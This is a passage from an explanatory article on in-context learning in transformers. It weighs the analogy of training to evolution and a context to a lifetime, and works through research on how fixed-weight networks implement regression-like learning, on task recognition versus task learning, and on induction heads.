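# In-context learning in transformers and learning within a human lifetime

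## What does it mean to compare training to evolution and a context to a lifetime?

In-context learning is a language model's improvement at a task because of the text it is given, without any change to the model itself. For instance, a model can often follow an unfamiliar rule after being given a few examples. This ability drew wide notice in 2020 with OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and some researchers have since interpreted it through a lifetime analogy. In this analogy, training corresponds to evolution, and what the model does with the text of a single session corresponds to what a person learns in a lifetime. If the analogy is right, it bears on how much a model can learn after training and where its values come from.

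### Weights, activations and the context

Today's language models are transformers, neural networks that read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Training adjusts a transformer's weights, a very large set of numbers that normally stay fixed once people start using the model. The text the model can draw on at one time is its context, or context window, which is limited to a maximum number of tokens.

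Suppose the context holds three invented lines, "mip → pimmip", "tas → sattas" and "dov → voddov", followed by "kel →". The rule is to write the word backwards and then forwards, and a capable model continues with "lekkel". The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. These temporary numbers are called activations. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw information from earlier positions, so the activations at the last arrow come to depend on the three finished lines. Each position has a "key", which helps determine how much later positions draw from it, and a "value", which is what they receive. The system stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid computing them again. Each run through all the layers, called a forward pass, yields one next token. The system adds that token to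 the context and runs the network again until the answer is complete.

Without the three lines, the same weights will produce something else after "kel →". The lines don't change the weights, so a new session starts without the rule. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls a real case in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (February 2026). An early model was given a list of house prices and floor areas and continued the pattern, in effect doing a linear regression, though not very well, on numbers that were new to it.

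Training works on the weights. In pretraining, the first phase, the network predicts each token of an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. Its error, or loss L, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent then changes the weights w by a small step:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The gradient ∇L shows how the loss would change if any one weight increased slightly, and η sets the step size. Developers repeat this update many times. In-weight learning includes these weight changes and those made in later phases, such as fine-tuning on narrower data or reinforcement learning from rewards.

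### A slow learner that produces a fast one

Meta-learning, the idea that one learning process might build another, is older than language models. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) describe it as a slow system that works across many tasks and tunes a fast system, which adapts to each new task. In one experiment, a network chose repeatedly between two levers with unknown chances of giving a reward. The chances stayed fixed for 100 trials, then the researchers reset the network's activations and drew new chances. On each trial, the network received its previous choice and the resulting reward as input. Over 20,000 of these 100-trial episodes, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the network's weights to increase the total reward.

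No fixed preference for one lever does well in a set-up like that. The weights that do well are those that make the network try both levers and settle on the better one, and after training the network kept adapting to new levers with its weights frozen. In general terms, the outer loop looks for weights w that minimise

E[ Σₜ loss( f_w(hₜ) ) ]

where the average E runs over tasks and hₜ is everything the network has seen of the current task up to step t. The inner loop is what happens to the output f_w(hₜ) as the history h grows and w stays put. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) draws the same line: the inner process needs few examples and takes place in activations, while the outer one needs many and takes place in weights. The two need not work alike. As *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out, the inner algorithm may have a different learning rate, a different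 way of updating, and leanings towards certain solutions that the outer algorithm lacks.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, applied this vocabulary to language models. It uses "meta-learning" for the whole two-loop structure and "in-context learning" for the inner loop. In the lever experiment, Wang and colleagues designed a series of tasks that forced the network to learn within each episode, whereas GPT-3's developers trained it to predict ordinary text. Plenty of ordinary text, such as lists, tables and worked exercises, also suits this kind of learning, because the early part of a document helps to predict the rest.

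### The analogy as its proponents put it

The AI researcher Jacob Buckman makes this comparison most fully in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. Buckman starts with the ways training seems to differ from human learning. Training takes several orders of magnitude more text than any person ever sees. Adding a skill by fine-tuning takes a large dataset, while a person may need only an explanation. Training on one skill can severely damage another (catastrophic forgetting), while human skills fade slowly. Networks also have separate phases of training and use, which people seem not to have.

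Buckman argues that training should be compared to evolution, and a context to a lifetime, rather than training to a lifetime. Like training, evolution was slow and could lose old abilities. It compressed an immense amount of ancestral experience into DNA, and it shaped each person before that person learned anything. A session with a model, like a life, takes in a stream of experience in order and picks up new skills from it quickly and with modest resources. The analogy fits well, but some of the similarities are unsurprising, because almost any slow process that sets up a fast one would match on speed, resource use and having two phases. Showing what the fast process can learn requires a different kind of evidence.

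Oliver Sourbut drew the same mapping in a 2023 comment on the forum LessWrong, pairing evolution of the genome with gradient descent on weights and an organism's learning with what a network does in context. Elsewhere in *All of Oliver Sourbut's Comments + Replies*, Sourbut calls the comparison of evolution with machine learning excellent in general but "worth using carefully and sparingly". Both Sourbut and Buckman think there is mathematics behind the first half of it. A simple version runs as follows. Let a parent with traits w have offspring w + ε, where the mutations ε are small and random with variance σ² in every direction, and let offspring survive in proportion to their fitness F. To a first approximation, the average mutation among the survivors is then

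σ²∇F(w) / F(w)

which is a step up the gradient of fitness, much as training takes steps down the gradient of the loss. The result needs a fixed fitness function and small mutations, and real populations also split into species. One critic in the discussion under *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* doubts that the connection amounts to more than local optimisation plus randomness. The mathematics does make it less odd to call gradient descent a kind of evolution. It has no bearing on whether in-context learning is a kind of childhood.

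Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) give a more biological version of the analogy in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*. They compare weights to a genotype and in-context learning to plasticity, the capacity of one genotype to produce different traits in different surroundings. Their example is the water flea *Daphnia*, which grows a protective helmet and a tail spine when it detects chemicals from predators. A flea with the same genes grows neither if the chemicals are absent. Likewise, the same weights produce different behaviour in different contexts. But plasticity is a weaker notion than learning. The flea develops one of two body plans that evolution has already prepared, whereas a person who learns chess gains knowledge that evolution did not supply. Comparing a context to a lifetime requires this second kind of change, and some of what models do in context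 may be closer to plasticity.

### What training leaves in the weights

Buckman names two weaknesses in the comparison. The first is that large language models have more parameters than human DNA could store. In his interview *Andrej Karpathy* (October 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts the genome at three gigabytes, which is about one byte per letter. Each letter needs only two bits, which would bring the total to less than one gigabyte. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The second weakness is that a model at "birth", when a session opens, is far more capable than a baby. Buckman suggests that developers may be packing more into the weights than biology packs into DNA. A reader of the post replied that parameter counts exaggerate the difference, because the working core of a model is probably much smaller than its full set of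 weights. Even so, the second weakness remains, because a model already knows English when a session opens.

Patel makes the same point to Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years. He argues that three gigabytes of DNA cannot specify every synapse in a brain, so evolution must have found an algorithm that does the learning later, within a life. Pretraining differs, in his view, because it supplies the knowledge itself rather than a way to find it. Karpathy is wary of comparisons with animals, because they came out of a process that nobody is running on computers, but he does call pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point with a lot built in. He replies to Patel that pretraining both picks up facts and sets up small circuits inside the network that carry out procedures, including in-context learning. Karpathy would like to remove much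 of the factual knowledge, which he suspects models rely on too heavily, and keep what he calls a cognitive core. His answer preserves part of the analogy, since the circuits correspond to what evolution supplies and the facts to what a person learns at school, but gradient descent puts both into the same weights.

Amodei, in his interview with Patel, gives up the one-to-one mapping. He is puzzled that models need trillions of tokens of training, far more words than a person ever encounters, yet a trained model with a context of a million tokens adapts very well within it. Human brains start with a great deal of inherited structure, while models start from random weights, so pretraining has to do some of what evolution did for us. Amodei therefore describes a scale from evolution through long-term learning and short-term learning to immediate reaction. He places pretraining and reinforcement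 learning between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. Patel asks why, if models learn so well on the spot, companies build special training environments to teach them to use particular office software. Amodei replies that the aim is broad ability rather than the particular skills, as it was when pretraining moved to wider collections of text. This explains why developers want variety in training, but it doesn't quite explain why a model that learns well in context could not pick up the software on the job, as a new employee would.

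Ilya Sutskever, of the AI company SSI, is more sceptical still. In *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Patel suggests both childhood and evolution as counterparts of pretraining. Sutskever replies that pretraining is an attempt to fill both roles, and that he does not think it has a human analogue. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model is trained on and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. Evolution may also have an advantage over pretraining. Sutskever cites a man who lost his emotions to brain damage and still did well on tests, but took hours to choose his socks. Something inherited had been guiding the man's decisions, and Sutskever is not sure that pretraining supplies it.

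In *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro argue that "learning" is the wrong word for what happens in training. They note that a person would need some 2,855 years of continuous reading to get through GPT-3's training text. They got the number from ChatGPT, but reading 300 billion tokens at a normal speed would take well over a thousand years. They define evolution as blind variation and selection over populations. Gradient descent fits this definition poorly, because it usually works on one network and computes the direction of each step. They also call the transformer's architecture, which engineers design, a "digital genome". If the architecture is the genome, training looks more like an individual's development than like evolution.

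### The rival mapping

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the general abilities of a human mind), Steven Byrnes argues that the code engineers write corresponds to the human genome, training corresponds to learning within a lifetime, and a trained model in a session corresponds to an adult thinking and acting. Engineers take the place of evolution. Byrnes points out that people, not automated search, invented all the well-known learning algorithms. He grants that GPT-3 "sorta" learns as information moves through its layers, but doubts that this is the kind of learning general intelligence needs. He argues that human learning never stops editing the brain, even during a conversation, and that a person without that editing would be like an amnesiac. A commenter under *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment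 strategies* adds that evolution "does not grow minds, it grows hyperparameters for minds", meaning the settings that govern how a brain will learn, whereas gradient descent shapes the finished circuits directly. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* also rejects the comparison with evolution, partly because of the role that culture played in human progress.

The two mappings agree about the machinery. They differ over how much of the learning that matters happens while the weights are fixed, and that is at least partly an empirical matter. It helps to break the lifetime analogy into five claims, since the earlier ones could be true and the later ones false:

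1. **Fixed weights can hold a learner.** Some setting of a transformer's weights must make it run a real learning procedure on its context. Mathematics and small trained networks can settle this.
2. **Real language models use one.** A model that writes "lekkel" may have worked out the rule from three lines, or it may have recognised a word game from its training data.
3. **The learning resembles ours.** This concerns what a model generalises and which mistakes it makes, and also whether a context is more like working memory, as Karpathy thinks, or like lasting change in a brain.
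4. **It can go as deep as a childhood.** People are capable of continual learning: they go on acquiring knowledge and skill for decades without losing what they had. Byrnes, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, doubts that activations alone can match a learner that changes its weights over millions of steps. One reply is that a model can also write notes to itself in its context and read them later.
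5. **Values form there too.** A person's upbringing shapes what they care about. A context can plainly change a model's expressed values, the priorities it states or shows in its answers and actions. The analogy needs it to change the operative values as well, the priorities that in fact steer the model's choices, whatever it says about them.

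## How can a network with fixed weights run a learning algorithm?

A learning procedure can be a fixed program, just as a program that sorts lists does not change when it sorts a new one. Least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to points, takes examples and a new input and returns a prediction. As *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out, an in-context learner takes the same kinds of input and returns the same kind of output. Unusually, nobody writes the in-context learner's procedure, so optimisation over many prompts has to produce it.

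On this view, a transformer's weights are the program and its activations hold the data. Researchers can show that weights implementing a learning algorithm exist by constructing them mathematically. They need experiments to show that training finds such weights, and they have mostly run these on small networks and simple numerical tasks. Neither the constructions nor the experiments establish what a large language model does with ordinary text.

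### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Suppose the context holds N examples, each with an input xᵢ and a target yᵢ, followed by a query x_q whose target is missing. The inputs are lists of numbers, and a linear rule y = w·x connects them to the targets (the dot product w·x multiplies matching entries and adds up the results). An ordinary program could learn w by gradient descent on the squared error

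L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of size η changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

If w starts at zero, the term w·xᵢ disappears and the step gives w = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the query is then

w·x_q = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q)

An attention layer can compute this sum. Attention weights each value according to the dot product of its key and a query vector from the current position. If the keys are xᵢ, the values are yᵢ and the query is x_q, the layer adds up yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q), and a constant in its weights supplies the factor η/N. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proved the equivalence in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). Their layer uses linear attention, which omits the softmax that standard attention uses to turn the dot products into positive weights that add up to one.

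The examples (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2) follow the rule "double it". With a query of 3 and a step size η of 0.25, the layer multiplies each input by the query to get 3, 6 and −3. It then multiplies these products by the targets to get 6, 24 and 6, which add up to 36. Since η/N is 0.25/3, or 1/12, the layer predicts 3. A program that ran one step of gradient descent would reach the weight w = 1 and make the same prediction.

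The right answer is 6, so one step is not enough. The first layer also subtracts the current inner weight's prediction from each target, which leaves 1, 2 and −1. A step from w = 1 on the original targets has the same effect as a step from zero on these leftovers, so a second layer can take another step by repeating the calculation with the same weights. This adds 18/12, or 1.5, to the prediction.

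| Layers | Leftover targets | Inner weight | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4, −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2, −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.5, −0.25 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

The remaining error halves at each layer. If the examples followed "multiply by five" instead, the same three layers would produce values approaching 15. The trained weights would be the same in both cases. In this construction, no layer needs to represent the inner weight explicitly, because the leftovers carry the information.

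The construction assumes that each token contains both an input and its target, but a prompt usually presents them one after the other. An earlier layer can copy them into the same token. When von Oswald and colleagues trained two-layer networks on separated inputs and targets, the networks came to match one step of gradient descent rather than two. Just before they did, the first layer's output at each position had begun to depend on the neighbouring token, which suggests that this layer was doing the copying. The method can also fit curves. Between attention layers, a transformer has feed-forward layers, which are small networks that process each position separately. These can transform the inputs so that a linear rule on the transformed inputs fits a curve, as the researchers showed with sine waves.

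Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, reached a similar result with a different method. They showed that a single transformer layer can copy, multiply, divide or add parts of its activations, and they built learning algorithms from these operations. One step of gradient descent needs only a fixed number of layers and a width proportional to the number of input dimensions. So a transformer does not have to be enormous to have weights that run a learning algorithm.

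### What training finds

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters only on regression problems. For each problem they drew a random rule with 20 weights, generated inputs and targets from it, and trained the network to predict each target from the examples before it. They then froze the network's weights and tested it on new rules. On a scale where always answering zero scores about 1, the network's squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares has no error from 20 examples on, because 20 noise-free equations determine 20 unknowns.

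The network could not have done this by recalling a similar rule from training. It had seen 32 million random rules, and even the best match among them would have left an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on only 10,000 rules, where the best match would have left an error of about 0.5, and it did nearly as well as the original. Networks trained on other kinds of function learned those too. One did as well as small neural networks trained by gradient descent on the same examples. Another learned unseen decision trees from 100 examples better than standard tree-fitting methods did.

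These scores show that the network learns from its context, but different algorithms can produce similar scores. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single layer of linear attention on problems with ten dimensions and ten examples, and compared it with the layer they had designed by hand. The two made almost the same predictions on 10,000 new problems. After a correction for scale, averaging the trained weights with the hand-designed ones did not change the loss. When inputs were larger than any in training, both layers got worse at the same rate. This is good evidence that they use the same algorithm, because two unrelated procedures that agree on familiar problems would probably differ on unfamiliar ones.

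For this simplest case, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) also proved, in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, that a single linear layer with the lowest possible training loss performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent. In this method, a matrix rescales the step and makes it longer in directions where the inputs vary little. If the inputs vary equally in all d directions, the matrix reduces to a single step size, n/(n + d + 1) for n examples. With ten dimensions, that is about 0.48 for ten examples and 0.99 for a thousand, so the best layer takes a smaller step when it has less data. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves that gradient descent on the weights reaches this optimum.

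The theory is weaker for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues show that, with suitable weights, a network with L layers carries out L steps of preconditioned gradient descent. They also show that some of these weight settings are critical points, where the gradient of the training loss is zero. A critical point may not be the best setting, and training may not reach it. In an experiment with three layers, though, the trained weights had the predicted structure, and the loss at these points was close to zero.

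With full transformers the best description depends on the size of the network and the noise in the data. Akyürek and colleagues trained networks of up to 16 layers on problems with eight dimensions. When a context has fewer than eight examples, many rules fit it perfectly, and least squares by convention picks the one with the smallest weights. Their largest network made the same choice, and its predictions stayed within a squared difference of 0.01 of least squares. When they added noise to the targets, the network moved to ridge regression, which pulls the weights towards zero. In one dimension, ridge regression estimates

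w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + λ)

For the three examples above, λ = 0 gives 12/6 = 2, and λ = 1 gives 12/7, about 1.71, with a prediction of about 5.1. The best λ is larger when the data are noisier. At every noise level the researchers tried, the λ that best described the network was also the best one according to statistical theory. Among smaller networks, those with a single layer were closest to one gradient step, though not very close. Those with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more resembled least squares.

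The researchers also looked for the intermediate results of a regression inside the network. They used probes, which are small separate models used to read a given quantity from the activations. On a four-dimensional problem, probes could recover the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ from about layer 7 and the finished weight vector from about layer 12, the same order as in a textbook calculation. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also tested networks trained on one unchanging rule, which have nothing to learn from the context. Probes recovered the sums much less accurately from these networks. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, but it fits the idea that the network builds a small model in its activations.

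### Gradient descent or a faster method?

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so how much each layer achieves matters. The deeper networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their performance matched that of a variant the researchers call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to make the problem easier to solve.

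Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that the improvement is too large for gradient descent. They compare transformers with Newton's method, a second-order method, meaning that it uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. For regression, the method repeatedly improves an estimate M of the inverse of S, the matrix of summed products of the inputs:

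M ← 2M − MSM

In the running example, S is just Σ xᵢ² = 6, and the inner weight is M times Σ xᵢyᵢ = 12. If M starts at 1/12, the weight is 1, as it was after one gradient step. Newton's method then moves the weight to 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992, whereas gradient descent moves it to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step. Newton's method squares the error, measured as a fraction of the right answer, so it falls from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256.

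To see which pattern a transformer follows, Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer network on 20-dimensional problems and fitted a new output stage to every layer to get a prediction at each depth. From the third layer to the ninth, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the transformer grew exponentially with depth, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. They then made the problems harder by giving the inputs 100 times as much variance in half of the directions as in the other half, with new directions for every problem. Gradient descent now needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations. They also proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can carry out k Newton iterations exactly.

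This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent in these networks, but it does not single out Newton's method. Fu and colleagues note that another method that estimates curvature also fits the pattern, and that a variant of gradient descent reached similar speeds in later work. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) analysed a two-layer linear transformer whose layers share the same weights, using two-dimensional problems. Once the context holds 15 or more examples, the best weights rotate the gradient as well as rescaling it, which no textbook method would suggest. Training seems to find whatever procedure reduces the error fastest with the layers available, and "gradient descent" describes that procedure well only in the shallowest networks.

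### Learning as inference about the task

A different account describes what the network computes and leaves open how. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one subject or format. To predict its next words, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading. They call this hidden property the concept. The prediction is then an average over the possible concepts, weighted by how probable the text so far makes each of them:

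p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Their version has an integral because concepts may vary continuously. Their example prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish". Biographies often move from a name to a nationality, so each example makes that pattern more probable. If the right concept starts with odds of 1 to 99 and each example is ten times as likely under it as under the alternatives, the odds after three examples are 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91 per cent.

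A list of unconnected people is unusual text, since biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can still succeed in a simplified model of text. Predictions become as good as possible as examples accumulate, provided that the difference between the right concept and the alternatives outweighs the confusion caused by the unusual format. Transformers they trained on artificial text of this kind learned in context, and their accuracy improved with more examples and with longer ones.

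This account is compatible with the regression studies. Ridge regression with the right λ gives exactly the Bayesian answer when the rules are drawn from a bell curve and the targets are noisy, and a network could calculate it by gradient steps or by Newton's method. The harder question is which concepts the network can choose from. The proof assumes that the right concept is among those that generated the training documents. A model that could only choose between familiar tasks would be recognising them, and could not learn a new one.

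Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, separated the two possibilities by limiting the number of rules in training. They trained eight-layer transformers on eight-dimensional regression with M different rules, where M ran from very few to about a million. The targets had noise of variance σ² = 0.25. Given a finite list of rules, the estimator with the lowest training loss averages the rules on the list, with weights proportional to

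exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² / 2σ² )

so that rules which fit the context badly count for almost nothing. Imagine that training had contained only the rules "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 4", and the context then shows the three doubling examples. The squared errors add up to 6 for the first rule and 24 for the second, and the weights are in the ratio of e⁻¹² to e⁻⁴⁸. The estimator settles on "multiply by 1" and predicts 3 for the query, and further examples of doubling only make it more certain. Ridge regression, which allows for any rule, gives a weight of 12/6.25 = 1.92 and predicts 5.76.

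With up to about 64 training rules, the networks behaved like the list-based estimator and did badly on new rules. With more rules, they moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then trained the networks on more examples of the same rules. With up to about 16,000 rules, this brought the networks closer to the list-based estimator. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules the effect reversed, and extra training made the networks better at rules they had never seen, even though memorising the list would have given them a lower training loss. In smaller networks the reversal came at a lower number of rules, and training them four times as long did not change that number.

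The number of rules needed was also modest, roughly doubling each time the researchers doubled the dimensions, from 8 to 16 to 32, even though the number needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially. The networks must therefore have learned something about regression in general. Choosing from a list of training rules is close to the water flea's plasticity. Past the threshold, the networks find rules that were not in their training, as the lifetime analogy requires.

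The test rules were new only in a narrow sense, however. Like the training rules, they were all linear and drawn from the same bell curve. The experiment shows that variety within a family of tasks can produce a learner for the whole family, but it doesn't show how well that learner would handle tasks outside the family. Raventós and colleagues add that nobody knows how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them, so the threshold gives no direct estimate for a language model.

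### A context as a temporary change of weights

If learning from a context resembles training, there should be some change of weights that would have had the same effect. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give a formula for it. Consider one transformer block, an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network whose first weight matrix is W. Let A(x) be what the attention layer passes on for a query x by itself, and A(C, x) what it passes on when the context C comes first. The block's output with the context is exactly what it would be without the context if W became W + ΔW, where

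ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|²

The proof is short. Without the context, the feed-forward network receives A(x) and multiplies it by W + ΔW. Since A(x)ᵀA(x) equals |A(x)|², the product ΔW·A(x) equals W(A(C, x) − A(x)), which is the contribution lost when the context was removed. The formula requires A(x) to be nonzero. ΔW is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have.

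As a two-dimensional example, let W have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), let A(x) be (1, 1), and let the context shift it to (3, 1). With the context, the first stage of the feed-forward network computes W(3, 1) = (3, 2). The shift is (2, 0), which W leaves unchanged, and |A(x)|² is 2. So ΔW has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and W + ΔW has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 2). Applying this changed matrix to the original (1, 1) also gives (3, 2).

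If the context stays the same but the question changes to x′, A(x′) might be (1, −1), and the context might again shift it by (2, 0), to (3, −1). The correct result is then W(3, −1) = (3, −2). But the ΔW from the first question turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), so the changed matrix gives (1, −2), the same result as with no context. The second question needs a ΔW with rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). The formula therefore gives a new update for each query, rather than a single update that the network could store and use for every later question. In practice the model calculates none of these updates, because it reads the context again through attention.

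Real transformer blocks also add their input to their output, so the exact equivalence requires changing a vector of constants as well as W. Dherin and colleagues extended the result to stacks of such blocks and checked it on a ten-layer transformer trained on regression. The network with the context and the altered network without it agreed to about one part in a million. They also looked for one fixed change that would work for many queries. In a one-layer network, they fitted a single matrix to the updates for up to 100 sample queries, and it worked nearly as well as the context on new queries. This result is promising for compressing prompts, although a single regression rule is about the easiest context to compress.

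The theorem's relevance to learning is debatable. The algebra works for any layer that takes in a context, even one with random weights, and for any context, even a useless one. Dherin and colleagues show that the successive updates, as the context grows token by token, can be written as steps of gradient descent. But they define the loss at each step from the update itself, and any sequence of updates could be described that way. They provide stronger evidence in a separate experiment, in which they took a trained regression network and fine-tuned its feed-forward weights on the same examples that they had put in the context. The implicit changes from the context and the explicit changes from fine-tuning reduced the error at similar rates and pointed in similar directions. So in that network, at least, reading the examples had much the same effect as training on them, though only the training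 had a lasting effect.

### From regression to language

Like the lever experiment, these studies trained networks on problems they could solve only by learning from the input, which consisted of exact numbers rather than words. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their mechanism to explain only a limited part of what larger models do, and even in their own experiments the match with their construction was looser when they used standard attention. Fu and colleagues describe a direct disagreement about language models. Dai and colleagues concluded that learning in context makes these models behave much as fine-tuning by gradient descent would, while Shen and colleagues argued that real models do not learn in context by gradient descent. *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* treats the two as distinct learning algorithms, which fits the finding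 that even small transformers soon depart from plain gradient descent.

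## Do large language models learn from context or recognise what they already know?

A network trained only on regression has to work out each new rule from the examples it is given. A large language model has already been trained on reviews, translations and quizzes, so it may use the examples in a prompt only to identify which familiar task to perform.

### Recognising a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan et al., 2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the inputs and labels in the examples but ignores which label belongs to which input. From some film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", it can tell that the task is to judge sentiment, and it then relies on what it learned about sentiment in pretraining. In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from the input-label pairs.

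Some prompts can succeed only if the model recognises a task it already knows. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) gives the example of a few English sentences paired with Spanish translations. A model will then translate new sentences, although a few pairs cannot supply Spanish vocabulary or grammar. When a model labels film reviews, it could get the right answers either by recognising the task or by learning it from the examples, so researchers change the example labels to find out which it is doing.

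| Labels in the examples | Recognition alone | Learning the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy should fall |
| Flipped ("positive" for bad reviews) | The model keeps to the usual meaning | The model follows the reversed meaning |
| Arbitrary symbols | The model guesses between the symbols | The model picks the right symbol |

Pan and colleagues used the last of these tests. They removed all hints about the task from the prompt and drew a new random pairing of labels and symbols each time, so training could not have supplied the answer.

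### What the label experiments found

Min and colleagues (2022) found that giving the examples random labels did little harm to performance. They concluded that models do not learn the relationship between inputs and labels from the examples. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) disagree in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They examined the probabilities behind the models' answers and how these changed as examples accumulated. They found that predictions almost always depended on the labels and that models could learn entirely new tasks.

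Random labels are a weak test of whether a model learns from the labels in its context. Suppose a model initially gives a high probability to the usual meaning of "positive", and each label is nine times as likely under the rule it fits, usual or reversed, as under the other. Among eight randomly labelled examples, about four will fit each rule, so the evidence cancels out and the answer depends on the initial probability. But eight flipped labels favour the reversed rule by 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1. A model that learns from labels could therefore be almost unaffected by random ones and still follow flipped ones.

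Wei and colleagues ran the flipped-label test in 2023 and found that the result depended heavily on model size. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that models of about GPT-3's size could eventually adopt the reversed labels, while smaller models could not. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the smaller models often disregarded the flips and answered from what they had learned in pretraining. Sufficiently large models could also classify inputs when the labels were unrelated in meaning to the task.

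Newer results make the difference between large and small models less clear. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* still finds that small models cannot flip their labels, and it cites work in which even hundreds of examples were often not enough. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested improved on flipped labels as examples were added, at least on tasks about understanding a given text, including one that swapped "hate" and "non-hate". Two of the models had only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters and were not pure transformers, although models built on attention improved the most. The two findings are compatible if a small model can move towards a reversed rule without fully adopting it. Kossen and colleagues saw something like this in their experiments, where examples never completely overcame the models' preferences from pretraining.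 By contrast, *In-Context Fixation* (2026) describes cases where the labels in the examples override semantics.

Theoretical results have tended to support recognition. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that a model can pick up a task from a limited number of examples if its pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks. They describe this as identifying a task more than learning one. Their conclusion, like the proof by Xie and colleagues, depends on assuming that the task was already in the training text.

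### Induction heads

Researchers have also looked inside language models for the parts that do this work. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which run attention side by side with different weights. Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a kind that completes repeated patterns. Suppose a text contains the invented words "vok zim", and "vok" turns up again much later. The network can predict "zim" in three steps:

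1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "zim" carries a record that "vok" came before.
2. When the network reaches the second "vok", the induction head searches the earlier positions for such a record and finds it at "zim".
3. The head copies "zim" forward, which makes it a likely next token.

The words can be arbitrary, so the head can complete a sequence that never occurred in training, which is a very simple form of learning from context. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads also play a major part in more general in-context learning, including in large models. In small models, the heads formed during training just as the models became better at using context, and removing them reduced that ability.

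However, literal copying is not enough to classify a new film review, because "Sentiment:" comes before "positive" in some examples and "negative" in others. Copying what followed it would make both words more likely without choosing between them.

### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, and Hendel and colleagues, working separately, found a more abstract mechanism, in which certain attention heads produce a compact representation of the task. Todd's group called this representation a function vector, and Hendel's called it a task vector. Researchers can extract it from one set of prompts and use it in another.

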